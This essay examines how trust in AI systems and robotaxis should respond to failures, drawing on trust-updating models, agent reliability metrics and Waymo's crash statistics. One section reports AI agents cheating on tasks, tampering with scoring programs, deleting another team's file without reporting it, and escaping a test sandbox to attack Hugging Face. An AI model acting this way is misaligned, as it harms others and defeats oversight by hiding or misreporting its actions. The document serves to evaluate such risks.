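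After Chernobyl, members of the panel that Eiser and White describe turned somewhat against a nuclear plant near them that was unconnected to the accident. Because the survey questioned the same people again, it could show that their earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones. AAA's two surveys cannot show whether the newly fearful drivers of 2018 had been enthusiasts or had already been close to saying they were afraid.

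Spillover also has limits. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, comfort with Level 5 cars, taxis and buses fell between 2019 and 2025, but comfort with Level 5 trains rose. People seem to have drawn a sensible distinction between machines on rails and those that have to deal with cyclists, school buses and other drivers, rather than reacting to full automation as a single category.

Spillover from machines was also weak in the cash games that Roberts, Levine and Risen ran, where players became less trusting after losing money to a person but not after losing it to an algorithm. However, losing a small sum to a program is very different from reading that a car has killed someone, and players can infer little about other programs from one program's choice in a game. The games therefore don't settle whether people generalise more from machines than from people, and neither do the AAA surveys, which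 have no human comparison. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same fatal mistake by a human driver and by a self-driving car, then ask how much people trust other human drivers and other companies' cars.

How far distrust *should* spread depends on what the systems have in common. Robotaxis from one company usually run the same software, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them, whereas one drunk driver is little evidence about other drivers. Cars from different companies may share very little. Users have more trouble seeing what chatbots share, because a shop's assistant and a bank's assistant can run on the same model under different names. If they do, a customer who catches the shop's assistant inventing a refund policy has some reason to doubt the bank's as well, but may have no way of knowing it.

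## How much of the asymmetry is sound reasoning

Slovic himself remarked that people learn more about a nuclear plant's risks from an accident than from a day without one. An observation is informative when it is much more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose someone thinks a plant is equally likely to be well run, with a serious accident every 100,000 days on average, or badly run, with one every 1,000 days. A quiet day is nearly certain at either kind of plant, so it raises their confidence that this one is well run only from 50% to 50.02%. An accident is 100 times as likely at a badly run plant, so it lowers their confidence to about 1%. They would then need about 4,650 quiet days, or almost 13 years, to get back to 50%.

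This person isn't biased. The fall is about 2,000 times as large as the rise, but a quiet day is also about 2,000 times as likely as an accident, so the two balance on average. Denrell (2024) explains why they must in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. If people could predict that new evidence would lower their estimate, they should have lowered it already. So when failures are rare, one failure should lower the estimate far more than one success raises it. To find a bias, researchers have to show that people react even more strongly than good reasoning requires.

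### Trust as a running record

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that helps separate the two. In it, a person keeps a running total *a* of good experience with a machine and a total *b* of bad experience, and their trust is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds *s* to *a*, and each failure adds *f* to *b*. The starting totals represent what the person believed before seeing the machine work.

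The model shows how many successes it takes to undo one failure. After the failure the totals are *a* and *b* + *f*, and *n* successes then raise the first to *a* + *ns*. Trust is back where it was when the two totals are in their old proportion:

(*a* + *ns*)/(*b* + *f*) = *a*/*b*, so *n* = (*f*/*s*) × (*a*/*b*).

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how good the record was before the failure. Any bias is in *f*/*s*, the extra weight the person gives to failures.

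| Totals before the failure | Weights | Trust before | Trust after one failure | Successes needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 100, *b* = 50 | *s* = 1, *f* = 1 | 0.667 | 0.662 | 2 |
| *a* = 100, *b* = 50 | *s* = 20, *f* = 50 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 5 |
| *a* = 1,000,000, *b* = 1 | *s* = 1, *f* = 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999998 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, one failure cancels a million successes, although the person weighs both equally. The better the record, the larger the asymmetry, so a large asymmetry doesn't prove bias. But trust in that row falls only from 0.999999 to 0.999998. The estimated chance of failure doubles, which could matter a great deal if failures kill people, but the fall in trust is too small to call a collapse. Sound reasoning of this kind explains why lost trust can take a long time to regain, but not how a single mistake could destroy it.

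With equal weights, a failure lowers trust *a*/*b* times as much as a success would raise it. The ratio is 9 to 1 when trust is 0.9 and 1 to 1 when trust is 0.5. When trust is below 0.5, successes have the larger effect. A measured ratio of loss to gain therefore means little unless we know the starting level of trust.

In the construction-robot experiment by Naderi and colleagues, trust fell 1.7 times as much after a failure as it had risen after a success. If we choose starting totals of successes and failures that reproduce the rise, and then give the failure the same weight as the success, the model predicts a drop to 57.8. The measured score was 57.0. Equal weighting accounts for almost all of the apparent asymmetry because one success and one failure together pull a score of 65 towards 50 rather than cancelling out. A questionnaire score is not an estimate of a success rate, but the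 ratio of 1.7 is still only weak evidence of bias.

Other results are harder to explain this way. In Cvetkovich and colleagues' nuclear survey, people with low trust found bad news more informative than people with high trust did. The model predicts the opposite for any fixed weights, so people who distrusted the industry must have weighed the news differently or believed less of the good news.

### How much extra weight people give to failures

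Extra weight on failures does lasting damage to calibration. If a machine succeeds in a fraction *r* of its tasks, trust in the model eventually settles at

*rs*/(*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

For a machine that succeeds 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.90 with equal weights. It settles at 0.78 with *f* = 50 and *s* = 20, which Guo and Yang use as an illustration. More experience won't correct this error, though it will eventually correct the trust of someone who merely starts out too pessimistic. The error is smaller for more reliable machines, at least in absolute terms. At 99% reliability, trust settles at about 0.975.

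Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures, with help from an automatic detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten reports and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most participants gave failures more weight than successes.

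But people differed a lot. Guo and Yang found three types, which they called Bayesian decision makers (whose trust followed the model), oscillators (whose trust swung widely) and disbelievers (whose trust stayed low whatever happened). *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same types among 45 people. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found them among 130 people, using a less accurate detector that was right in only 62–70% of trials. The table gives the average fitted weights for each group in Chung and Yang's study, and how often people in each group looked at the pictures themselves before deciding.

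| Type | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Trials checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 51% |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 78% |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 54% |

On average, a failure had a weight of 2.57 and a success 1.64, a ratio close to the 1.5 in Slovic's data. But the largest group gave failures slightly less weight than successes, and nearly all of the extra weight on failures came from the 25 disbelievers. If this holds more widely, hardly anyone has a ratio near the average of 1.5. Most people would weigh failures and successes almost equally, and a minority would be extremely hard to win over.

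However, it isn't clear that failures made the disbelievers distrustful. Their average starting totals imply trust of about 0.18 before the first trial, and they had reported lower expectations of automation in an earlier survey. The researchers also sorted people into groups partly by how low their trust was. If someone's trust never rises, a model fitted to their data will give successes little weight, whatever keeps their trust from rising.

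The disbelievers' trust was certainly too low, typically about 0.12 for a detector that was right roughly two times in three. Their distrust lost them points because they neglected a second task while checking the pictures, but they did no worse at finding threats. If missing a threat had carried a larger penalty, checking the pictures might have been the best strategy among the participants.

A more recent experiment suggests that people often react too little to how an AI system performs. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI assistant for ten rounds on each of three tasks. Before each task, participants estimated how accurate the AI would be and said how they would revise that estimate after one correct or one incorrect answer. The researchers used these answers to calculate how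 far each person's estimate should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief. The estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. This does not obviously fit the idea that people give up on a system after one mistake, although the analysis combined correct and incorrect answers, so it can't show whether errors had the larger effect.

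### When failures deserve extra weight

Giving a failure more weight than a success can also be correct. The model assumes that people see every outcome as soon as a task ends. That was true in the drone experiments, but it often isn't true for chatbot users. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts failures in conversations with AI by type. In one very common type, the AI pursues a different goal from the user's, but its reply is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. In another, the AI gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

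If some failures look like successes, each failure a user notices probably means there were others the user missed. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and its users notice about 43% of its errors. Someone who weighed visible failures and apparent successes equally would end up with trust of about 0.96, which is too high. Someone who gave visible failures 2.5 times the weight, as in Guo and Yang's illustration, would end up at about 0.90, which matches the system's actual accuracy. Few people will have made this calculation, and some may be right by luck. But a weighting that is a bias in a laboratory may usefully correct for unnoticed errors in everyday work.

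*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution by analysing how several apparent biases could arise in people who reason correctly but don't fully trust the information they are given. A user who doubts that a fluent answer is correct *should* learn less from it than a researcher who knows that it is. Before calling a reaction excessive, researchers need to ask how much people trusted the evidence.

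The model also treats all failures as equally bad. In Bhat and colleagues' experiment, a drone advised a soldier whether to use an armoured vehicle to search each house. Deploying the vehicle took about ten seconds, so bad advice could waste that time or leave the soldier injured. The researchers considered both possible harms when judging whether the advice was good, but then recorded only success or failure. A participant who lost more trust after the injury than after the delay would look inconsistent, although the reaction makes sense. Users can avoid this problem by counting severe failures separately, but a count of zero only loosely limits how common such failures could be.

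### When an old failure should stop counting

Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's ability stays the same, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Developers update AI systems often, sometimes without telling users, and the old version's track record is only indirect evidence about the new one.

The model can account for a system update by shrinking both totals. Suppose someone's totals are *a* = 900 and *b* = 100, so their trust is 0.90, and they decide that the old record should count only a tenth as much for the new version. The totals become 90 and 10. Trust is still 0.90, but with both weights equal to 1, the next failure lowers it by 0.9 percentage points instead of 0.09. It is therefore reasonable to react more strongly to a failure just after an update, even if the failure is no worse than earlier ones.

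Developers would prefer users to forget a system's failures and remember its successes, which is fair only if an update removed the cause of the failures and left everything else alone. Whether the cause remains matters much more than how long ago the failure happened. For example, if a navigation app sent drivers down a closed road because of one outdated map, users can reasonably disregard that failure once the map is replaced and someone has checked the route. If a chatbot invented a legal case, preventing it from inventing that particular case is not enough, because it may still tend to invent others.

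Sometimes a failure is caused by how the company works. If a developer released a faulty system because it skipped a safety test, that failure is still a reason to distrust its later models, even a completely new one, until there is evidence that the company now runs the test.

Biswas and colleagues found that people who rated an AI ten points higher at the end of one task rated it three or four points higher at the start of the next. The researchers regard a complete reset as the rational response, because an AI may be good at one task and bad at another. That seems too strict. The system and its developer are the same, so performance on one task is some evidence about the next. In this experiment, though, the carry-over was misleading. The AI was right 90% of the time on questions about pictures and 30% of the time on grammar, so anyone who did the pictures first had reason to expect too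 much on grammar.

### Why a lie counts for more than an error

Even honest, careful developers release systems that make mistakes, so a mistake is weak evidence about honesty. A proven lie is much stronger evidence, because honest developers are seldom caught in one. Suppose that in a given year 60% of honest developers and 80% of dishonest ones have a serious fault come to light, while 1% of honest ones and 30% of dishonest ones are found to have concealed something (an honest developer might have one employee who hid a report). Someone who was 90% confident in a developer's honesty should still be 87% confident after the fault, but only 23% confident after the concealment.

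A lie about test results can also mean that the existing record was wrong from the start, whereas an ordinary error only adds one failure to it. Suppose a developer reports ten failures in 1,000 tests, which suggests that its system is 99% reliable. If it later emerges that the developer reported only one in every five failures, there were actually 50 and the system was 95% reliable.

This is the strongest argument for Slovic's remark that a single event can destroy trust in an instant, and it doesn't assume any bias. It would also explain why his students reacted so much more strongly to falsified records than to a serious accident that the plant brought under control. But it applies only to a *proven* lie. An accusation deserves less weight, and a company's early account of an incident can be wrong because nobody knew the facts yet.

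Good events can also be more diagnostic than bad ones. *Attitude Formation Through Exploration* (Fazio, Eiser and Shook, 2004) mentions earlier research in which bad information affected impressions of people more than good information did, but the reverse held for traits where good information was more diagnostic. Skill is a plausible example. Solving a very hard problem shows that someone can do it, while failing shows little because most people would fail.

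The same event can even be informative for one belief and nearly useless for another. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the overconfident AI's errors changed people's general trust in it more than its correct answers did. But people learned how much weight to give its stated confidence almost entirely from its correct answers, with a learning rate of 0.55 after correct answers and 0.05 after errors. With the underconfident AI, they learned this almost entirely from errors.

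### Believing less and risking less

People can also stop relying on a system without thinking any worse of it. Suppose a success is worth *G* to a user, a failure costs *L*, and the user believes that the system will succeed with probability *p*. Relying on it is worthwhile when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means when

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

Say a chatbot saves 10 minutes when it is right, and a mistake takes 90 minutes to repair. A user should rely on it if they are more than 90% sure it is right. If a mistake takes 990 minutes to repair, about two working days, they need to be more than 99% sure. Someone who is 95% sure should use it in the first case but not in the second.

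People may therefore change their behavior after hearing about an incident because they have learned how serious the consequences of a failure can be, not because they think failure is more likely. A lawyer who reads that a judge has fined a colleague for citing cases invented by a chatbot may already have known that chatbots invent cases. If the lawyer stops using a chatbot for research, we can't conclude that they trust its answers less. A developer that responds by publishing better accuracy figures might not address the lawyer's reason for stopping.

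In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for an AI's advice less often when money depended on their answers, although the AI was no less accurate. They may have become more careful without changing their opinion of the AI. Or the money may have made them think harder about whether the advice was any good, and so changed their opinion. To tell these explanations apart, researchers should ask people how often they expect the system to be right as well as whether they would use it.

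### Why distrust lasts

Slovic argued that distrust perpetuates itself partly because it keeps people away from experiences that could correct it. Fazio and colleagues tested this mechanism with a computer game in which players saw 36 beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Eating some beans added ten points of energy and eating others took ten away, and players learned a bean's effect only if they ate it.

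After three rounds, 88 students correctly identified 77% of the bad beans but only 61% of the good ones. Players who mistook a bad bean for a good one discovered the mistake when they ate it, but if they mistook a good bean for a bad one, they left it alone and never found out. In a second experiment, some players also saw what each rejected bean would have done, and for them the difference disappeared. This is strong evidence that avoidance caused the difference, since players who paid more attention to bad outcomes should still have learned more about the bad beans.

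In the last experiment, the researchers gave 75 students a tip, supposedly from an earlier player, about one kind of bean. Students wrongly told that these beans were good soon tried them, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as students who had been told the truth. Many of those wrongly told that the beans were bad never discovered the mistake. A false bad reputation can therefore last much longer than a false good one.

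However, players in the game learned a bean's effect immediately. Where users can't recognise a failure, as with much of the medical advice chatbots give, an undeserved good reputation can also last.

High stakes make the problem worse. In one version of the game, bad beans took away ten points and good ones gave two, while in another, good beans gave ten and bad ones took away two. Players ate 63% of the beans in the first version and 73% in the second. The more cautious players also had a larger gap between what they knew about bad beans and about good ones. Stakes are distinct from beliefs, but they can distort beliefs over time, since people who stay away because a failure would be serious also stop learning how likely one is.

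The experiments did find one bias that avoidance cannot explain. When players judged new beans that were equally similar to known good and known bad ones, they tended to call them bad, even if they had seen the effect of every bean during the game. They made these judgments after the game, when they had no points to protect. A computer simulation of the learning process reproduced the gap in learning but not this extra pessimism. If people judge AI systems in the same way, a new product that equally resembles one known to be good and one known to be bad will start at a disadvantage.

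Distrust can persist even among people who have no bias, which Denrell calls the hot stove effect. In Denrell's example, people try an option twice, then ten more times if the results were good on average, but only once more if they weren't. The results vary randomly around a true average of zero, yet about 59% of people end up with a negative average, because one more result is usually not enough to offset a bad start.

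Perfect Bayesian reasoners do a little better. Their beliefs are right on average, but in Denrell's simulations 53% to 58% of them still end up too pessimistic. The optimists are fewer, but they have more experience and hold stronger views. A poll could therefore find that most people think a system is worse than average when it isn't, even if they had all reasoned correctly from their own experience.

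Evidence from robot studies fits this account but can't confirm it. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), people's trust tended to fall further when they took manual control instead of letting the robot deliver. They may have lost trust because they no longer saw the robot succeed, or they may have taken control because their trust was already falling. Confidence did recover in the robot betting study, where participants had to keep watching.

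The bean game also suggests a remedy, which is to let people see results without taking the risk themselves. A sceptic can test a chatbot with little risk by asking questions whose answers they already know. People who think a self-driving car might kill them shouldn't ride in one just to find out how safe it is, so they have to learn from other people's journeys. Customer reviews are a poor substitute, as Denrell points out, because people avoid badly reviewed products, so mistaken bad reviews are rarely corrected. Records of every journey, including the uneventful ones, would not have this problem.

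## Combining rare severe failures and frequent successes in one judgment of reliability

Even with a complete record of a system's journeys or answers, people have to decide how much weight to give one that killed somebody against a million uneventful ones. Most start from the average success rate, which is easy to calculate and compare. This rate is misleading because it counts all failures as equally bad, as does the trust-updating model described earlier. Two AI agents can each complete 99% of their tasks even if one fails by producing badly formatted tables and the other by deleting files.

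An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Suppose one agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, and another fails at random a tenth of the time. Users can learn not to give the first agent the tasks it fails at, but they have to check everything the second one does.

### Expected harm

The obvious repair is to multiply the probability of each kind of failure by how bad it is, then add up the results. This gives the expected harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the safety of AI agents this way. An AI model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a wrong charge to a customer. If it finds any, the task gets the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is then

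safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average weight of those tasks).

Suppose Agent A commits a severe violation in 1% of its tasks and no other violations. Its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Agent B commits a minor violation in 10% of its tasks and never a severe one, so its score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975, which ranks it below Agent A even though Agent A is more dangerous.

The problem is the weights, which make one severe violation only as bad as four minor ones. The ranking reverses once a severe violation counts for more than ten minor ones. If a minor violation is a refund that falls a dollar short and a severe one is a leaked medical file, most people would consider the leak more than ten times as bad.

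So expected harm rests on the value judgment that some fixed number of small harms always equals a large one. That is reasonable for money, but harder to accept for deaths and other irreversible harms. Expected harm also works poorly for disasters too rare to measure. If a disaster is so harmful that it dominates the total, it matters a great deal whether its probability is one in a million or one in ten million, and there may be no data to distinguish the two.

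Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents reported online, shows how much depends on the exchange rate. An AI classifier rated 38.1% of the incidents as minor (a recoverable loss), 17.1% as significant, 3.4% as severe (irreversible or critical harm) and nearly all the rest as negligible. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the severe incidents account for 16% of the total harm. If each step up the scale counts ten times as much as the one below, they account for 62%. A developer using the first set of weights would mostly work on small faults, and one using the second would mostly work on disasters. (These are unverified reports from people who chose to post, so they can't show how much harm agents really do.)

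### Worst cases, curves and hard limits

Investors who worry about ruin often calculate the average loss in the worst 1% or 5% of cases. The same method works for AI agents, and it can change which of two agents looks safer.

| Measure | Agent A (severe violation in 1% of tasks) | Agent B (minor violation in 10% of tasks) | Looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without a violation | 99% | 90% | A |
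| Expected harm per task | 0.010 | 0.025 | A |
| Average harm in the worst 5% of tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | A |
| Average harm in the worst 1% of tasks | 1.00 | 0.25 | B |
| Chance of a severe violation | 1% | 0% | B |

Choosing the cut-off is the value judgment in this method. Agent B looks safer with any cut-off below 4%, and Agent A looks safer with any cut-off above it. Harm outside the worst cases doesn't affect the result, however common it is. The method also fails for disasters much rarer than the cut-off. If an agent commits a severe violation in one task in a million, the average harm in its worst 1% of tasks is only 0.0001.

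Engineers can put off the choice by drawing a curve that shows, for each level of severity, how often a system causes harm at least that bad. Rabanser and colleagues credit their formula to a 1981 paper by Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, but Kaplan and Garrick argued that capturing risk takes a whole curve rather than a single number. The curves for Agents A and B cross because B causes harm more often, but A causes severe harm more often. The curves describe both agents accurately, but a buyer can't tell from them which agent to choose.

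A regulator can draw a limit line on the chart and accept only systems whose curves stay below it. The slope of the line reflects a value judgment about how to weigh large accidents against small ones. A line that allows accidents killing at least 100 people to happen a tenth as often as accidents killing at least 10 treats each death roughly equally. A steeper line treats one large accident as worse than several small ones that kill the same number of people. Because the limit applies to each service separately, ten services could each stay just under the line while together causing far more harm than the regulator would accept from one.

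A hard limit reduces the chart to one requirement, that severe failures must be rarer than some fixed rate. Rabanser and colleagues cite the Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Setting such a limit means judging that no amount of ordinary usefulness can make up for exceeding it. A system that barely meets the limit is treated as just as acceptable as one that is a hundred times safer. The limit can also rule out a system that would prevent more severe harm than it causes.

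### Why the agent study keeps safety separate

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is how similar an agent's results, methods and costs are when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results.

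Their consistency measure shows whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, which a success rate does not. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, it scores (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts at every task therefore scores 0.36. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails at the others has the same success rate but scores a perfect 1.

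The reliability score leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted part of the score, severe violations in 1% of tasks would lower the total by only 0.0025, and a gain of 0.01 in consistency would cancel that loss. Safety is instead a hard constraint, and any worsening counts as a breach.

Even when the safety score is kept separate, an agent can make up for severe violations by committing fewer minor ones. A company that required a safety score of at least 0.98 would approve Agent A and reject Agent B. The study partly avoids this problem by also reporting how often violations happen, their average severity and, for customer service tasks, the number at each severity level. To prevent such offsetting, a hard limit should apply to the number of severe violations.

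The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA's 165 tasks involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had solved before, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when their instructions were reworded. Newer models stated more accurate levels of confidence on average, but on GAIA they were no better than older models at telling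 their right answers from their wrong ones.

Safety was one area that did improve. The newest models broke rules much less often in customer service, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. But the study used one software setup for each set of tasks and relied on an AI model to judge violations. The newest models it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the strongest available, so the results are more useful for deciding how to measure reliability than for choosing an agent today.

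### What a cheating rate leaves out

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. One test measures only how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

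A cheating rate counts each run with cheating equally, even though the harm can differ greatly. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, which spoils a test but may do little other damage. In another case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Outside Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

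Astra cheats a tenth as often as Neon, so its cheating would do more harm overall only if each instance were on average more than ten times as damaging. Nothing suggests that it is. Differences in severity would have to be very large to outweigh a gap as wide as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they could easily decide which of two closely ranked models is safer. A company choosing between two such models would want to know how often each agent destroyed something or crossed a security boundary.

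An average over scenarios also hides whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them. An agent that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, the same as one that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The company could keep the first agent away from the kind of work where it cheats, but would have to supervise all of the second agent's work. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, so buyers can check for this. They should also allow for chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, but its plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

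### How much a clean record proves

A hard limit on severe failures is useful only if someone can check that a system meets it, and the commonest evidence is a record without any severe failures. Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of failing and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

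(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. A test on 50 rats that finds no cancer therefore rules out only cancer rates above about 6%.

The rule shows how little we can learn about severe failures from a small test. The customer service simulation has 26 tasks with five attempts each, for a total of 130 runs. An agent with no severe violations in those runs could still commit one in up to 2.3% of tasks. This bound is optimistic because five attempts at the same task are not independent. If each task counted only once, the bound would be about 11%.

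Testing alone is impractical for verifying very strict limits on failure rates. To show that catastrophic errors happen less than once per billion flight hours, an airline would need three billion hours without one, or about 342,000 years of continuous flying for a single aircraft. Safety engineers therefore also study how a system can fail and what would stop each failure from becoming a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

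Road deaths are somewhere in between. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates in its release *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 273 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher than this. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.99, which raises the required distance to 303 million miles. Showing that the cars are at least twice as safe as the 2025 average would take about 545 million miles without a death.

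### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance needed to assess the risk of fatal crashes if there had been no deaths. There had been some deaths, but the mileage provides much stronger evidence about injuries, which are far more common.

By Waymo's count, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over all the miles Waymo's cars drove, that is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, or 82% fewer. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The comparison depends on Waymo's estimate of the human rate, which assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

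Outside researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American insurance institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Both comparisons are with human drivers as a whole, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show whether, or by how much, a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

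Waymo reports about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Three is a small number and may be low by luck, but if eight were typical, the reduction would still be 86%.

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, an article on a Texas law firm's website, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026 and says that nobody has proved what caused them. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and a passenger in another vehicle died. Shaban reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. Another fatal crash happened in Tempe in September 2025. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that a vehicle in Dallas struck a pedestrian in August 2026 and threw them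 into the path of an empty Waymo.

A comparison of robotaxis with human drivers must treat crashes that someone else caused the same way for both. Police usually blame the other party in Waymo crashes. Boing Boing (2025) describes an Arizona television station's review of 71 police reports, in which officers found the Waymo at fault in 13% of crashes. But the human death rate also includes blameless drivers, such as those hit while waiting at a red light. Leaving them out would lower that rate, and robotaxis would then need more miles to show that they beat it.

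The Dallas crash happened after June, which leaves two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 per 100 million. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, the expected number of events at which two or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. The upper bound is then about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national death rate of 1.10. Bringing the bound down to the national rate would take about 570 million miles with only two fatal crashes.

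The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes and covers every kind of road. Waymo advises against using national averages and says it does not yet have enough miles for a meaningful test of fatal crashes. At the national rate there would have been about three deaths over this distance, which is too close to two to show any difference. The miles so far do establish that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes in the cities where they drive. The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that the cars also reduce deaths, but there are too few miles to establish that.

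That inference calls for caution, partly because careful driving prevents some deaths better than others. A robotaxi that never speeds avoids deaths caused by its own speeding, but it can do little when another car hits it from behind. The injury figures show a similar pattern. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

### New roads, new software and near misses

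The rule of three assumes that future trials will resemble past ones. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. Injury crashes fell in all five areas, so a sixth city with similar streets would probably benefit too, but the reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The city miles are only indirect evidence about safety on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, even though their record on city streets had not worsened.

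The cars also change. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's constant updates make it hard to draw firm conclusions from old miles. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few for each version. Both points are right. If only the last 50 million miles came from the current version, and none of them involved a death, the upper bound on its death rate would still be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate.

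Some failures also come from hardware rather than software. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off. A fleet's early miles, when the cars are new, may provide little evidence about mechanical failures like this.

Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether a software fix had kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses with their lights flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents add nothing to its injury rate. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may run into the road, and a regulator that waited for a crash would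 learn about the hazard too late. Counting near misses gives earlier evidence, as long as such events sometimes lead to severe harm.

### Combining a clean record with other evidence

The true failure rate does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below a 95% upper bound, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before anyone saw its record. Bayesian methods take this into account, but they normally require a prior, which states how probable every possible failure rate was beforehand. Nobody can honestly specify a prior in that much detail for a new system, and when severe failures are rare, there are too few data to correct a bad one.

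Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. An assessor states only a belief that they can defend. The method then uses whichever complete prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the system after the data are included.

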